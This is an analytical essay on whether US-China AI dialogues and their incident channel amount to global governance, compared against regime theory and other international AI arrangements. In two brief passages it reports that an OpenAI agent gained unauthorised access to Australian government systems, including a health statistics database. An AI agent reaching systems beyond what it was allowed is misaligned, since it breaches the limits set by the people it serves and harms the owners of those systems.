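# Whether US-China AI agreements count as global governance

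## What the United States and China have agreed on AI

In September 2026 the United States and China, which lead the world in AI and compete hard over it, agreed to hold a government dialogue on AI and to open a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The agreement raised a question that scholars of international relations have long debated in other fields, which is whether an arrangement between two states can count as global governance. Global governance is the whole set of rules, bodies and practices, public and private, through which governments and others handle problems that cross borders. The United Nations runs a process on AI that is open to every state, while the other 191 UN members take no part in the US-China talks.

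Washington agreed to the dialogue while rejecting global governance of AI. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) quotes a post by Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, who wrote that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Whether the dialogue counts as global governance depends partly on what the two governments have promised each other, and the public record of those promises is short.

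### Treaties, political commitments and readouts

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Companies train and run these models on compute, or computing power, which in practice means very large numbers of specialised chips. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run.

A treaty is an agreement between states, almost always in writing, that is governed by international law. A state that breaks a treaty commits a legal wrong against the other party. A political commitment is a promise between governments that is not legally binding. A government that breaks one may lose trust, or the other side may stop keeping its own promises, but the injured side has no legal claim.

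A document's title does not determine whether it is legally binding. In 1994 the International Court of Justice held that the minutes of a meeting, signed by the foreign ministers of Qatar, Bahrain and Saudi Arabia, created legal obligations between Qatar and Bahrain. The judges looked at the terms of the minutes and the circumstances of the signing, and gave little weight to what Bahrain's minister later said he had intended. Washington and Beijing have avoided the word "treaty", but that alone does not show that their agreements are non-binding. It also matters whether there is an agreed text, signatures and language of obligation, which are the usual marks of a legal bargain.

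Most of what outsiders know about US-China agreements on AI comes from readouts, which are each government's own accounts of a meeting. Each government chooses what to leave out and does not need the other's approval. Officials have very probably negotiated any sentence that appears in both readouts, but a sentence that appears in only one is that government's account alone.

### Geneva and Lima, 2024

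Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed at their California summit in November 2023 that their officials should talk about AI. The officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The American delegation came from the National Security Council and the State Department, and China's foreign ministry led the Chinese one. They issued no joint statement. American officials reported raising concerns about the misuse of AI, including by China. The Chinese side reported objecting to American restrictions on China's AI industry and arguing that the UN should be the main channel for governing the technology. Neither government promised to do anything, and there was no second round.

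Biden and Xi met in Lima on 16 November 2024. Both governments reported that the two leaders had affirmed the need to keep the decision to use nuclear weapons under human control. They also reported a more general statement about developing military AI prudently and responsibly.

This is still the most specific point of substance on which the two governments' written accounts match, but it is only a political commitment. The leaders signed nothing and gave neither side a way to verify the other's compliance. The wording is also narrow. It covers the decision to use a nuclear weapon and leaves both militaries free to put AI into early warning, planning or communications. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, a newsletter article from May 2026, summarises proposals by several Chinese specialists. One of them, Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University's Center for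 International Security and Strategy, has called a total ban on AI in nuclear command, control and communications unrealistic, and wants the two countries to work out more detailed "red lines". According to the article, the two sides held no formal discussion of AI risks in the two years after Geneva.

### Beijing, May 2026

After Donald Trump visited China from 13 to 15 May 2026, China's foreign ministry announced that the two presidents had held a "constructive exchange" on AI and agreed to establish an intergovernmental dialogue on it. The ministry did not give an agenda, a list of participants or a date.

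The American version, which came mainly from Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, was more specific. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* reported that Bessent counted coming talks on "AI protocols" among the visit's three most important achievements. He said the talks aimed to stop powerful AI models from spreading to non-state actors. The Chinese announcement mentioned no such aim. Before the summit, China's ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, had spoken of a "race to the top" on safety, which suggests a wider agenda than Bessent's. The presidents may have agreed to talk without agreeing on what to discuss.

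In May, Trump and Xi agreed to hold talks on AI. Some news aggregators have since described the outcome as a signed AI safety pact, but the official texts do not support this. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), dated 17 May, opens by claiming that Trump "reached consensus" with Xi on several issues, which is the language of a summit summary. The Chinese announcement concerned a dialogue still to be established. In July, the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) relayed a Reuters report that officials had not yet set dates for a first meeting. In September, both governments again announced the establishment of the dialogue, without referring to a safety agreement already in force.

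Specialists were lukewarm about the summit at the time. In *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, a DigiChina forum hosted at Stanford, the sociologist Junmin Wang judged it "almost unfruitful" on the core questions of science and technology. Bessent had indicated that the AI talks could start within four to eight weeks, but they started after eighteen weeks.

### The first session, 20 September 2026

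The session took place in New York on the Sunday before Xi's state visit to Washington. Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the Chinese side, and Bessent led the American side, which included US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer. *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, describes the tone and principles of the trade talks at some length. It has only one sentence on AI, reporting that the two teams also held dialogues on AI-related issues.

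Four days later, Chinese commerce ministry spokesperson He Yadong placed this "first dialogue" under the existing economic and trade consultation mechanism, at its eighth round, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). "First" must mean the first under that mechanism, or under Trump, since the Geneva talks came two years earlier. He Yadong said the two sides had reached consensus on tariff reductions, a trade council, an investment council and the extension of an earlier trade arrangement, but on AI the spokesperson reported only that the dialogue had happened.

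Diplomats and national security staff ran the 2024 Geneva talks, but the officials who negotiate tariffs ran these. That gives the AI dialogue senior attention and a regular calendar. It probably also ties the dialogue to trade relations, so a collapse over tariffs could end the AI talks too.

According to Stan, the American side proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security. Chinese specialists also supported the idea. Xiao Qian, deputy director of the same Tsinghua centre as Sun, had called in May for a way to communicate about AI incidents, and had warned that one side might mistake a malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack.

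### The Washington summit, 23–25 September 2026

The summit produced the fullest written record so far, in two separate documents. The White House issued a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), late on 25 September. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026) the next day, and the State Council, China's cabinet, published the same wording on AI. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) prints the American and Chinese passages together.

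| | The White House | China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Status of the talks | The two countries "established" them | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of them |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | To exchange views on risks and benefits |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
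| Channel | Bilateral, for "SI incidents" | Bilateral, for "AI incidents" |
| Name of the technology | Both leaders agreed to call it "super intelligence" | No such agreement; "AI" throughout |

The two governments' wording overlaps so closely that officials must have settled the passage jointly. The differences are small, and the oddest is over the name. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI in general, and the White House presented it as a shared choice. Beijing kept the ordinary term and did not mention any agreement to change it. This is most likely a difference in presentation, but it could give the governments grounds to dispute the channel's scope. Many researchers use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical system far more capable than any human, and under that definition a channel for "SI incidents" would cover almost nothing that has happened so far.

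The September texts lack the usual marks of a treaty. Each government issued its own document in its own words, and neither passage on AI contains a signature, a date of entry into force or legally binding language. The Chinese title refers to "deliverables and understandings" without distinguishing which items are which. The AI dialogue is seventh on that list, immediately before the American welcome for two giant pandas on lease to Zoo Atlanta. In a separate paragraph after the list, the ministry adds that the two armed forces intend to soon finalise a memorandum on preventing crises and communicating during them. This shows that the two governments will plan a more formal instrument when they want one, but they announced no such plan for AI.

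According to their own statements, the United States and China have committed to one more meeting by the end of November and some kind of communication channel. At the meeting, they need only exchange views, which officials can do by attending and talking.

The channel could matter more, but the governments have published almost nothing about it. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that some people had likened it to the Cold War "red telephone". Berkowitz added that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to trigger its use, or what sort of notice each side would give. Stan likewise found no definition of an incident in the American fact sheet. The American proposal had set the threshold at national security threats, but the agreed wording does not include it. Officials may have dropped the threshold or kept it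 in an unreleased document.

*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* reports that an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to an Australian government portal in June 2026. The September texts leave unclear whether Washington would have to inform Beijing of such an event, how quickly it would have to do so, and whether Beijing would have to reply.

CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, though analysts valued the working groups it created as a way to keep disputes from escalating. That assessment seems fair for the AI items too.

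### Shenzhen, 19 November 2026

Bessent discussed the dialogue again in a November speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations. According to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by the Russian state agency Sputnik, he described it as a way to protect both countries from AI risks and prevent misunderstandings. The channel would let either side promptly warn the other of serious incidents. This explains the purpose more clearly than either September text does, but "serious" is still undefined. Bessent also indicated that the two governments were still establishing the channel.

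Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported that in their public remarks, Trump warned of regulation hampering innovation while Xi called for human control of the technology. The Chinese readout, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), contains one sentence on AI, in which Xi urges the two countries to coordinate against AI safety risks and to ensure that AI "always remains under human control". Xinhua did not present this as something Trump had accepted. The readout contains nothing on military AI, and no report on the exchange that both governments had scheduled for November.

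The next day Bessent gave a very different account on American television. He said the presidents had agreed "that humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters story. In the same sentence he added that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", and he later spoke of launching a "major military operation".

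These versions describe different rules. An AI system that picks a target for a single drone strike is making a military decision, but few people would call the strike a major military operation. "Involved" is just as vague, since it could describe a commander who weighs the evidence for an hour or an operator who presses a button to approve the system's recommendation. Diplomats normally settle such points in writing, but neither government has published a statement that includes the understanding. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, observed that neither side had explained how it would work.

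The Shenzhen understanding is much broader in subject than the 2024 Lima commitment, but much weaker in form. Both governments put the Lima commitment in writing, though it covered only nuclear weapons. The Shenzhen understanding may cover all military uses of AI, but it rests on one American cabinet member's account. Oral agreements can be binding under international law, so the lack of a text does not quite prove that this one is non-binding. But a court would need evidence that both leaders meant to bind their states, and China has not publicly confirmed that the conversation went as Bessent described.

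The two countries continued to compete throughout. Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted Chinese access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. Bessent saw no conflict between these restrictions and the military understanding.

As of early December 2026, the two governments have a dialogue, a channel whose rules they have not made public, and a few understandings about human control, the latest of which is only verbal. None of these is a treaty or obliges either government to limit, test or disclose any AI model. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where, according to AsiaOne, they will apparently have to settle the tariff cuts and the future of the trade truce.

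## What makes an arrangement international and what makes it global

An arrangement is international if two or more states make it, and nobody disputes that the Lima statement on nuclear weapons and the AI incident channel qualify. The word "global" is harder to apply. Scholars of international relations use it with both "regime" and "governance", and the two phrases lead to different answers about what Washington and Beijing have done. Most of the standard definitions were written between 1982 and 2009 with trade, nuclear weapons and the environment in mind, but they apply to AI with little adjustment.

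### Regimes and one-off agreements

In *Structural Causes and Regime Consequences*, Krasner (1982) defined an international regime as a set of principles, norms, rules and decision-making procedures "around which actor expectations converge" in one area of international relations. Principles are beliefs about facts, causes and right conduct. Norms are standards of behaviour, defined as rights and obligations. Rules prescribe or forbid specific actions, and decision-making procedures are the usual ways participants make and carry out joint choices. World trade has all four. Governments believe that trade makes countries richer (a principle), accept that they should not discriminate between trading partners (a norm), cap their tariffs on particular goods (a rule) and revise the caps in rounds of negotiation (a procedure).

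Krasner distinguished regimes from agreements, following the political scientist Robert Keohane. An agreement can be a single bargain that ends once both sides have done their part. A regime has to outlast shifts in power and interest, and it makes later agreements easier to reach. Krasner also cited the political scientist Robert Jervis on the restraints that armies observed in Korea and other limited wars, such as not bombing sanctuaries. Jervis did not count these restraints as a regime, because the two sides kept to them only while it suited them.

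Krasner's definition of a regime requires neither a minimum number of states nor worldwide reach, so the US-China understandings could form a regime without being global. They only just begin to look like one. The two governments have agreed to meet, which counts as a procedure, and they seem to share a belief that AI incidents could be dangerous. But they have published no rules, and the arrangement is less than three months old. The evidence for a regime would be stronger if one government used the channel to report an embarrassing failure during a tariff dispute, when silence would serve it better in the short run.

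Rivalry makes that less likely. Krasner noted that regimes are scarce in security affairs and have no role where each state cares only about the size of its lead over the other. Competition over AI is partly like this, as the American chip restrictions show, though neither country would gain from a war that began with a misread malfunction. In the same volume, Susan Strange doubted the whole concept of regimes. She thought that talk of them hid the underlying power and interests, and that the arrangements themselves are easily upset when bargaining power shifts. On that view, the label given to the US-China deal matters much less than which country has the AI chips.

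### Why counting states is not enough

In 1990 Keohane defined multilateralism as "the practice of co-ordinating national policies in groups of three or more states". By this definition the US-China dialogue is bilateral, and it would become multilateral if Britain or India joined. In *Multilateralism*, Ruggie (1992) objected that the definition is too broad. The League of the Three Emperors, a nineteenth-century pact among Germany, Austria-Hungary and Russia, met it with three members but was a traditional alliance.

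Ruggie's stronger example was the trade policy of Nazi Germany after 1934. Under Hjalmar Schacht, who designed it, Germany negotiated separately with each partner over which goods to exchange, in what quantities and at what prices. Germany often bought more than it sold, and then required the partner to spend the balance on overpriced German goods or invest it in Germany. Payments went through the two central banks at artificial exchange rates, so no foreign currency changed hands. Ruggie observed that Schacht could have extended these deals to every country in the world without making the system multilateral, because each deal stood alone and discriminated against everyone outside it.

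Such arrangements lack what Ruggie called "generalized" principles of conduct, meaning rules that apply to a whole class of actions regardless of the parties' particular interests. For example, under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the main postwar trade treaty, a country that cut a tariff for one member had to cut it for all of them. Governments negotiated many GATT tariff cuts in pairs, and this rule then extended the cuts to the other members. Ruggie made the same distinction in security. In an alliance, state A promises to help B if C attacks, while in a collective security system A also promises to help C if B attacks, so nobody knows in advance who the enemy or the victim will be.

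Partners in a bilateral bargain expect each favour to be matched by another, while members of a multilateral arrangement expect the benefits to even out over the years. The US-China AI dialogue fits the bilateral pattern because it is part of a trade negotiation, where either side can easily exchange a concession on AI for one on tariffs.

Ruggie thought two states could form a regime, and mentioned that scholars in the 1980s had discussed one for the superpowers, but he did not count such a regime as multilateral. By his standard, adding Britain to the incident channel would change little if the three governments kept separate bargains about what to report to whom. If Washington and Beijing instead promised to warn any state threatened by an AI incident, the rule would be general in Ruggie's sense, even with only two governments making the promise, because it would protect countries that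 neither had in mind. The September texts contain no such promise.

### Governance without a government

The word "governance" covers far more than "regime". In *Governance, Order, and Change in World Politics*, Rosenau (1992) first distinguished governance from government. Both are systems of rule that serve some purpose, but a government has formal authority and police to enforce its decisions, whereas governance rests on shared goals and can work without either. Rosenau also placed governance above regimes, because each regime deals with one issue and conflicts between regimes have to be settled. During the Cold War, for example, the United States and the Soviet Union gave arms control priority over the free movement of people. Disputes about Soviet Jewish emigration interrupted their trade talks but never their arms talks. The United States and China have not yet shown whether they would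 give AI incidents similar priority over trade.

Rosenau said explicitly that matters between two states belong to the global order. Rosenau noted that few activities on the world stage aim at worldwide consequences, but those with narrow aims are still part of that order. Rosenau's later definition, quoted at length in *Global Governance as a Perspective on World Politics* (Dingwerth and Pattberg, 2006), is broader still. It includes systems of rule at every level, "from the family to the international organization", as long as someone's exercise of control has repercussions across borders.

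Practitioners arrived at a similarly broad definition in the Commission on Global Governance, an international group made up almost entirely of people from public life. Its 1995 report, *Our Global Neighborhood*, defined governance as everything that people and organisations, in or outside government, do to run their shared affairs. Its first example is a neighbourhood cooperative that looks after a water pipe. At the global level, it includes campaign groups, multinational companies and the capital market alongside governments. By this definition, an AI company that holds back a dangerous model takes part in global governance, as does a ministry that negotiates a treaty.

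Lawrence Finkelstein complained in 1995 that global governance "appears to be virtually anything", then listed what it might involve. His list, reproduced in Koenig-Archibugi's *Global governance* (2019), includes creating and exchanging information, formulating principles, mediating disputes, adopting rules, disaster relief and keeping the peace. The US-China incident channel is meant for exchanging information, which comes first on the list.

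Dingwerth and Pattberg traced part of the confusion to the word "global", which can mean the topmost level of human activity, above the national and the regional, or all the levels together. They also found that writers used "global governance" both for things that already happen in world politics and for a political programme, usually one with more cooperation and a stronger UN. The second distinction helps to explain the American position. When Michael Kratsios of the White House warned against a drift toward global governance, he was rejecting the programme, which his government can do while still taking part in the activity that scholars call global governance.

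### Two questions in one

The question of whether a US-China agreement "counts as global governance" can mean two things. The broad question is whether the agreement is part of global governance in the wide sense that Rosenau and the Commission gave the term. It trivially is, as are a fishing agreement between Norway and Russia and a technical standard that private engineers write for the internet. An agreement can meet this definition whether or not it is useful, fair or important.

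The narrow question is whether the agreement is, or could become, a global regime, meaning a single arrangement for one problem, open to all states and meant to apply worldwide. People have reason to disagree about this, because the answer matters a great deal to governments outside the talks. Much argument about the US-China talks confuses the narrow question with the broad one. For example, when someone points out that a deal between the leading AI powers would shape the whole world, which answers the broad question, someone else may reply that 191 UN members had no part in it, which answers the narrow one.

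### The smallest group that can solve a problem

In *Minilateralism*, a Foreign Policy magazine article, Naím (2009) argued that governments should stop trying to get nearly 200 countries to agree and instead invite the smallest number that can have the largest impact on a given problem. Scholars call such a deal minilateral. Naím called this number the "magic number" and put it at about 20 for trade and for climate change, 21 for nuclear proliferation, 19 for HIV/AIDS and a dozen for African poverty. According to *New Multilateralism* (2021), governments that met resistance in the big international bodies had already turned to "a messier form of multilateralism".

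Naím bases most of his numbers on countries' shares of a total. The 20 largest polluters accounted for 75% of greenhouse gas emissions, and the members of the G20 for 85% of the world economy. The climate figure measures what political scientists would call coverage, the share of a problem-causing activity that the parties to an agreement account for. The AIDS figure measures suffering instead. Naím's 19 countries accounted for nearly two thirds of AIDS-related deaths, but they may not be the countries best able to stop the disease. For AI, the countries that suffer most and those best able to prevent the harm could differ widely. A handful of countries develop frontier models, but a cyberattack carried out with one could hit people in any country.

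Naím expected excluded countries to call small-group deals undemocratic, and answered that the deals should stay open to any country "willing to play by the rules agreed upon by the original group". Under this plan, countries that join later must accept rules they did not help write.

### Five tests

These definitions suggest five questions about any arrangement: who may join it, who writes and changes its rules, whom the rules bind, whom it affects, and whose problem it addresses. An arrangement can be global in one of these respects but not in another, which is the main reason for considering them separately.

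Joining an agreement can require meeting conditions as well as following a formal procedure. *Multilateralism with small and large numbers* (Kahler, 1992) describes the multilateralism that the United States promoted after 1945 as having "an impulse to universality", with relatively low barriers to entry. Countries still had to meet conditions to join GATT, the International Monetary Fund or the World Bank. If an AI agreement admitted any state able to evaluate frontier models, most states would be unable to join, even though it was formally open to them. The whaling convention of 1946, by contrast, sets almost no conditions. Any government can join by notifying the United States, which keeps the treaty's records, and landlocked Switzerland and Mongolia are both members.

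The whaling convention is much less global in whom its rules bind. Japan withdrew in 2019 and resumed commercial whaling. Norway remains a member but hunts whales under a formal objection to the ban. Under the law of treaties, an agreement creates no duties or rights for a state that is not a party to it unless that state consents. The main exception is customary law, which grows out of the general practice of states. For a regime to apply worldwide, states therefore have to join it more or less one by one. Political commitments such as the US-China understandings are not legally binding on anyone, so the relevant question for them is who made the promise and to whom.

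A few states can write a rule that binds many others, even in an organisation that is open to new members. In 2004 the UN Security Council adopted Resolution 1540, which requires every state to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons out of the hands of terrorists and other non-state groups. The resolution binds all UN members, and any peaceful state may apply to join the UN. But only the 15 governments then on the Council wrote it, and five of them could have vetoed it. Ruggie made a related point about organisations. The Comintern, the international association of communist parties that Moscow ran between the world wars, had a headquarters and members in many countries, but Ruggie did not consider it multilateral.

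The test of effects is the easiest for a powerful state to pass. When the US Federal Reserve raises interest rates, borrowers on every continent pay more, but its decision is not even an international arrangement. Similarly, if the United States and China agreed to delay the release of a certain class of AI model, users in Kenya and Brazil would also have to wait, even though their governments had made no commitments and had no vote on the agreement.

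Some problems concern only a few countries. Wild polar bears live in five, counting Greenland as part of Denmark, and in 1973 those five signed an agreement that protects all of them. No other state can join, and hardly any would have a reason to. The political scientist Oran Young, whom Rosenau quotes, listed the polar bear and whaling arrangements as international regimes and remarked that regimes often involve only some of the world's states. A small group is enough when its members both cause the problem and bear the consequences. If everyone bears the consequences, the few countries that cause the problem may still be able to solve it, but they are then deciding matters that also concern other countries.

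The five tests should not carry equal weight. Whether a regime is global depends on who may join and whom the rules are meant to cover, because "global" implies both openness and worldwide application. Who writes the rules determines whether members take part on equal terms. The regime's effects and the nature of the problem explain why outsiders care, but on their own they show only that an international arrangement has global consequences. Readers who think results matter more than form will weigh the tests differently.

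### Five AI arrangements compared

The US-China incident channel is one of several international arrangements on AI. The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) lists others, including the Hiroshima AI Process of the G7, a club of seven rich democracies in which the EU also takes part. Japan launched the process when it chaired the G7 in 2023. That October the leaders published a set of principles and a voluntary code of conduct, under which organisations that develop advanced AI are to test their systems for risks, publish the systems' limitations and share information about incidents. Japan later gathered several dozen other countries into a Friends Group that supports the process. Those countries can endorse the code, but the G7 wrote it. China belongs to neither the G7 nor the Friends Group.

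The members of the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, negotiated a treaty on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The EU and 11 other countries, including the United States, Japan and Argentina, took part in the negotiations, and the treaty opened for signature in September 2024. It binds a state only after that state has ratified it and it has entered into force, which takes five ratifications. Council members and the countries that helped negotiate the treaty can join as of right. Any other state needs an invitation, which existing parties can block. The obligations cover public authorities, while each party chooses how to deal with the risks from private companies. The treaty excludes national defence, so it would not apply to the malfunctioning military system that worries Chinese and American specialists.

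The World AI Cooperation Organization makes the most ambitious claim to the word "global". Representatives of 29 countries, not including the United States, signed an agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026 to establish it. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) reports that it will be an independent intergovernmental body, based in the city, that will promote international cooperation and global governance on AI. *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (Stan, 2026) calls the agreement a treaty, which puts it in a different legal class from anything Washington and Beijing have agreed. AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026) reports that the signatories included Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, along with 10 African and 12 Asian countries.

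The next day China's state news agency ran the story under the headline *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). Twenty-nine countries are about 15% of the UN's 193 members. The number has apparently since grown to 38, or about 20%, according to *China Ratifies Its New World AI Cooperation Organization, With 38 Founding Members* (Mchunu, 2026), a blog post relaying a Chinese foreign ministry briefing. The post also reports that China has ratified the agreement and would welcome more members.

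The organisation is so far more global in ambition than in membership, but a low count does not settle the matter, because GATT started with 23 countries and grew into the basis of world trade law. The narrow question depends on whether any state can join on the same terms as the founders, and whether the members adopt rules they mean to apply everywhere. China's invitation is a good sign on the first point. On the second, the ministry spokesman described the organisation's focus as practical cooperation and building AI capacity in developing countries, which is useful but involves few rules.

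The United Nations has the only forum on AI that every state has the right to join. The General Assembly set up the Global Dialogue on AI Governance by consensus in Resolution 79/325, and the first session met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. More than 4,200 participants came from nearly 170 states, according to *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), a post on EJIL: Talk!, the blog of the European Journal of International Law. The same resolution created a scientific panel of 40 experts, who serve in a personal capacity and summarise the evidence on AI once a year without prescribing policy. The Dialogue and the panel deal only with non-military AI.

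| | Who may join | Who writes and changes the rules | Whom the rules bind | Whom the effects reach | Whose problem it addresses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US-China incident channel | No provision for other states | Washington and Beijing | Nobody in law; the two governments have made a political commitment | Everyone, if a warning prevents a clash; few people otherwise | Mainly the two rivals', though a war between them would harm others |
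| G7 Hiroshima process | The G7; other countries can join a support group | The G7 | Nobody in law; companies follow the code voluntarily | Users of those companies' models in any country | Every country's: the risks of advanced AI |
| Council of Europe AI convention | Members and negotiating states; others by invitation | The negotiating states; all parties must accept an amendment | States that ratify, once it is in force | Mostly people in those states | Every country's: threats to rights and democracy |
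| World AI Cooperation Organization | China invites all states | The member governments, with China as initiator and host | States that ratify | Mostly developing countries, if the plans go ahead | Every country's, with an emphasis on access to AI |
| UN Global Dialogue and scientific panel | Every UN member | The General Assembly, with one vote per state | Nobody | Potentially everyone; so far, mostly participants | Every country's, excluding military AI |

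None of the five arrangements has both universal membership and binding rules. The two treaties bind the states that ratify them, but many governments have signed neither. Four of the five address problems that every country has, which suggests that the scale of a problem is a poor guide to the scale of the arrangement. The incident channel has the fewest members but also addresses the narrowest problem, so its form suits its purpose better than its membership alone would suggest. It would suit that purpose less well if the United States and China went from warning each other to deciding which models the rest of the world may use.

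The table also shows that the G7 process and the incident channel differ little in kind. In each case a few governments wrote the terms, made no legal commitment and kept control of any changes. Ruggie's distinction still separates them, because the G7 code sets the same standard for any developer of advanced AI, including companies unknown to the governments that wrote it, while the channel concerns two named states.

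### Whether a universal forum that binds no one governs

Unlike the channel, the UN Dialogue lets any state attend and requires no action afterwards. It would clearly count as global governance under Finkelstein's list, since the participants exchange information and the panel produces it. Koenig-Archibugi's tighter definition requires setting up and running systems of rules that help people coordinate and cooperate. The Dialogue has not produced any such rules, so under that definition it is at most a place where governance might begin.

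It also falls short of a regime, because Krasner's definition requires participants' expectations to converge, and in Geneva they diverged on basic matters. EJIL: Talk! found that the EU, Australia and Uruguay grounded their statements in human rights law, while the joint statement of the Group of 77 and China, which represents most developing countries, did not mention human rights, dignity or freedom. Many participants called for coordination, but they said little about where states should address AI as a danger to peace and security. Of the recurring themes, wider access to the technology had the best prospects. According to the Center on International Cooperation, the central tension in any universal process is that broad participation makes the forum legitimate but also makes it hard to agree on more than the minimum everyone will accept.

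Rosenau's standard is stricter. He wrote that a system of rule works only if the majority of those it affects accept it, "or, at least", the most powerful of them do, and that a system that does not work is not governance. Two governments that kept a modest promise about AI incidents could meet that standard, while a forum of 170 states could fail it if the countries with the most advanced AI ignored what they heard there. By this measure, the incident channel may turn out to govern more than the Dialogue, even though it is much further from being a global regime.

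A body can influence what governments do without binding them. Dingwerth and Pattberg credit the assessments of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change with a significant impact on national and international policy. Like that panel, the UN's AI panel reports evidence without giving orders, and it could also influence policy if governments came to rely on its findings, for instance by using its account of what counts as a serious AI incident. The Dialogue next meets in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, when the co-chairs are expected to look for common understandings on the priorities for governing AI.

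## The view that a US-China agreement is not global governance

UN Secretary-General António Guterres and many of the governments outside the talks hold that a US-China deal on AI is not global governance. Washington and Beijing in effect agree. But Guterres and those governments think AI requires more than such a deal, while the Trump administration thinks the deal goes as far as it should.

### The complaint from outside the talks

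At the launch of China's World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai in July 2026, Guterres said that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies" and that every nation needs a seat at the table, Xinhua reported. In September, he urged the countries at the forefront of AI to strengthen their dialogue, and also called for a multilateral framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). He seems to regard bilateral talks as useful preparation for rules that every state would help to write.

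AI came up in 128 of the 194 statements in that September's General Assembly debate, up from five statements four years earlier, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) collects some of the demands. President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan of Türkiye called for a UN convention on AI, saying such a treaty was long overdue. President Lee Jae Myung of South Korea proposed a Global AI Hub so that no country would miss out on the technology's basic benefits. Pakistan supported calls to slow the development of frontier AI, but warned that "pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping".

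Pakistan's worry applies to a deal between the United States and China. If the two countries agreed to slow down, they would keep the models they had already built, and everyone behind them could find it harder to catch up.

Some middle powers complain that the two countries change the terms without warning. ORF Middle East, a think tank, described the United States and China as an AI "duopoly" after the May summit in Beijing. India, the Gulf states and several countries in South-East Asia had based their plans on Washington keeping advanced chips away from China, and some had made concessions to align with American policy. Then the US Commerce Department reportedly cleared sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to about ten Chinese firms. ORF Middle East thought these countries could reasonably ask what they had gained from their concessions. The November restrictions have since moved American policy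 the other way, which does not make planning easier.

The most concrete case is Australia, whose prime minister disclosed on 23 September that an OpenAI agent had got into a government database of health statistics. The incident channel that Trump and Xi announced that week might let Washington warn Beijing about such an event, but nothing in the published texts would help Australia. Also on 23 September, Yoshua Bengio, co-chair of the UN's scientific panel on AI, asked the Security Council for a common definition of AI incidents and a shared system for reporting them. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and Anthropic's, Dario Amodei, also asked for international incident reporting, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026).

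### Who had joined what by 2024

Supporters of a UN process most often cite a figure from *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), a report by the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI, whose members are experts serving in a personal capacity. The body checked which states were party to a sample of seven AI initiatives from outside the UN: the AI principles of the OECD (a club of mostly rich countries), the G20's AI principles, the drafting group for the Council of Europe's AI convention, a declaration by the Global Partnership on AI, a statement by G7 ministers, and the declarations from the AI summits at Bletchley Park and in Seoul. Only the seven members of the G7 were party to all of them. Another 21 countries were party to just one, and 118 were party to none.

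| UN regional group | Member states | Party to none of the seven | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Western Europe and others | 29 | 0 | 0% |
| Eastern Europe | 23 | 1 | 4% |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 33 | 25 | 76% |
| Asia and the Pacific | 54 | 44 | 81% |
| Africa | 54 | 48 | 89% |

This result is partly due to the choice of sample. Countries outside the G7 could not have joined its statement, and the G20 is almost as closed. The advisory body also left out UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics and two General Assembly resolutions from 2024, as it acknowledged in its report. If it had counted them, the number of states party to none would have fallen to roughly zero. The figure therefore measures access to exclusive groups, which still matters because those groups wrote the most detailed commitments.

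China appears to have been party to only two of the seven, the G20 principles and the Bletchley declaration. Yet it is one of the two leading powers in AI, so this measure is a poor guide to who has influence over the technology.

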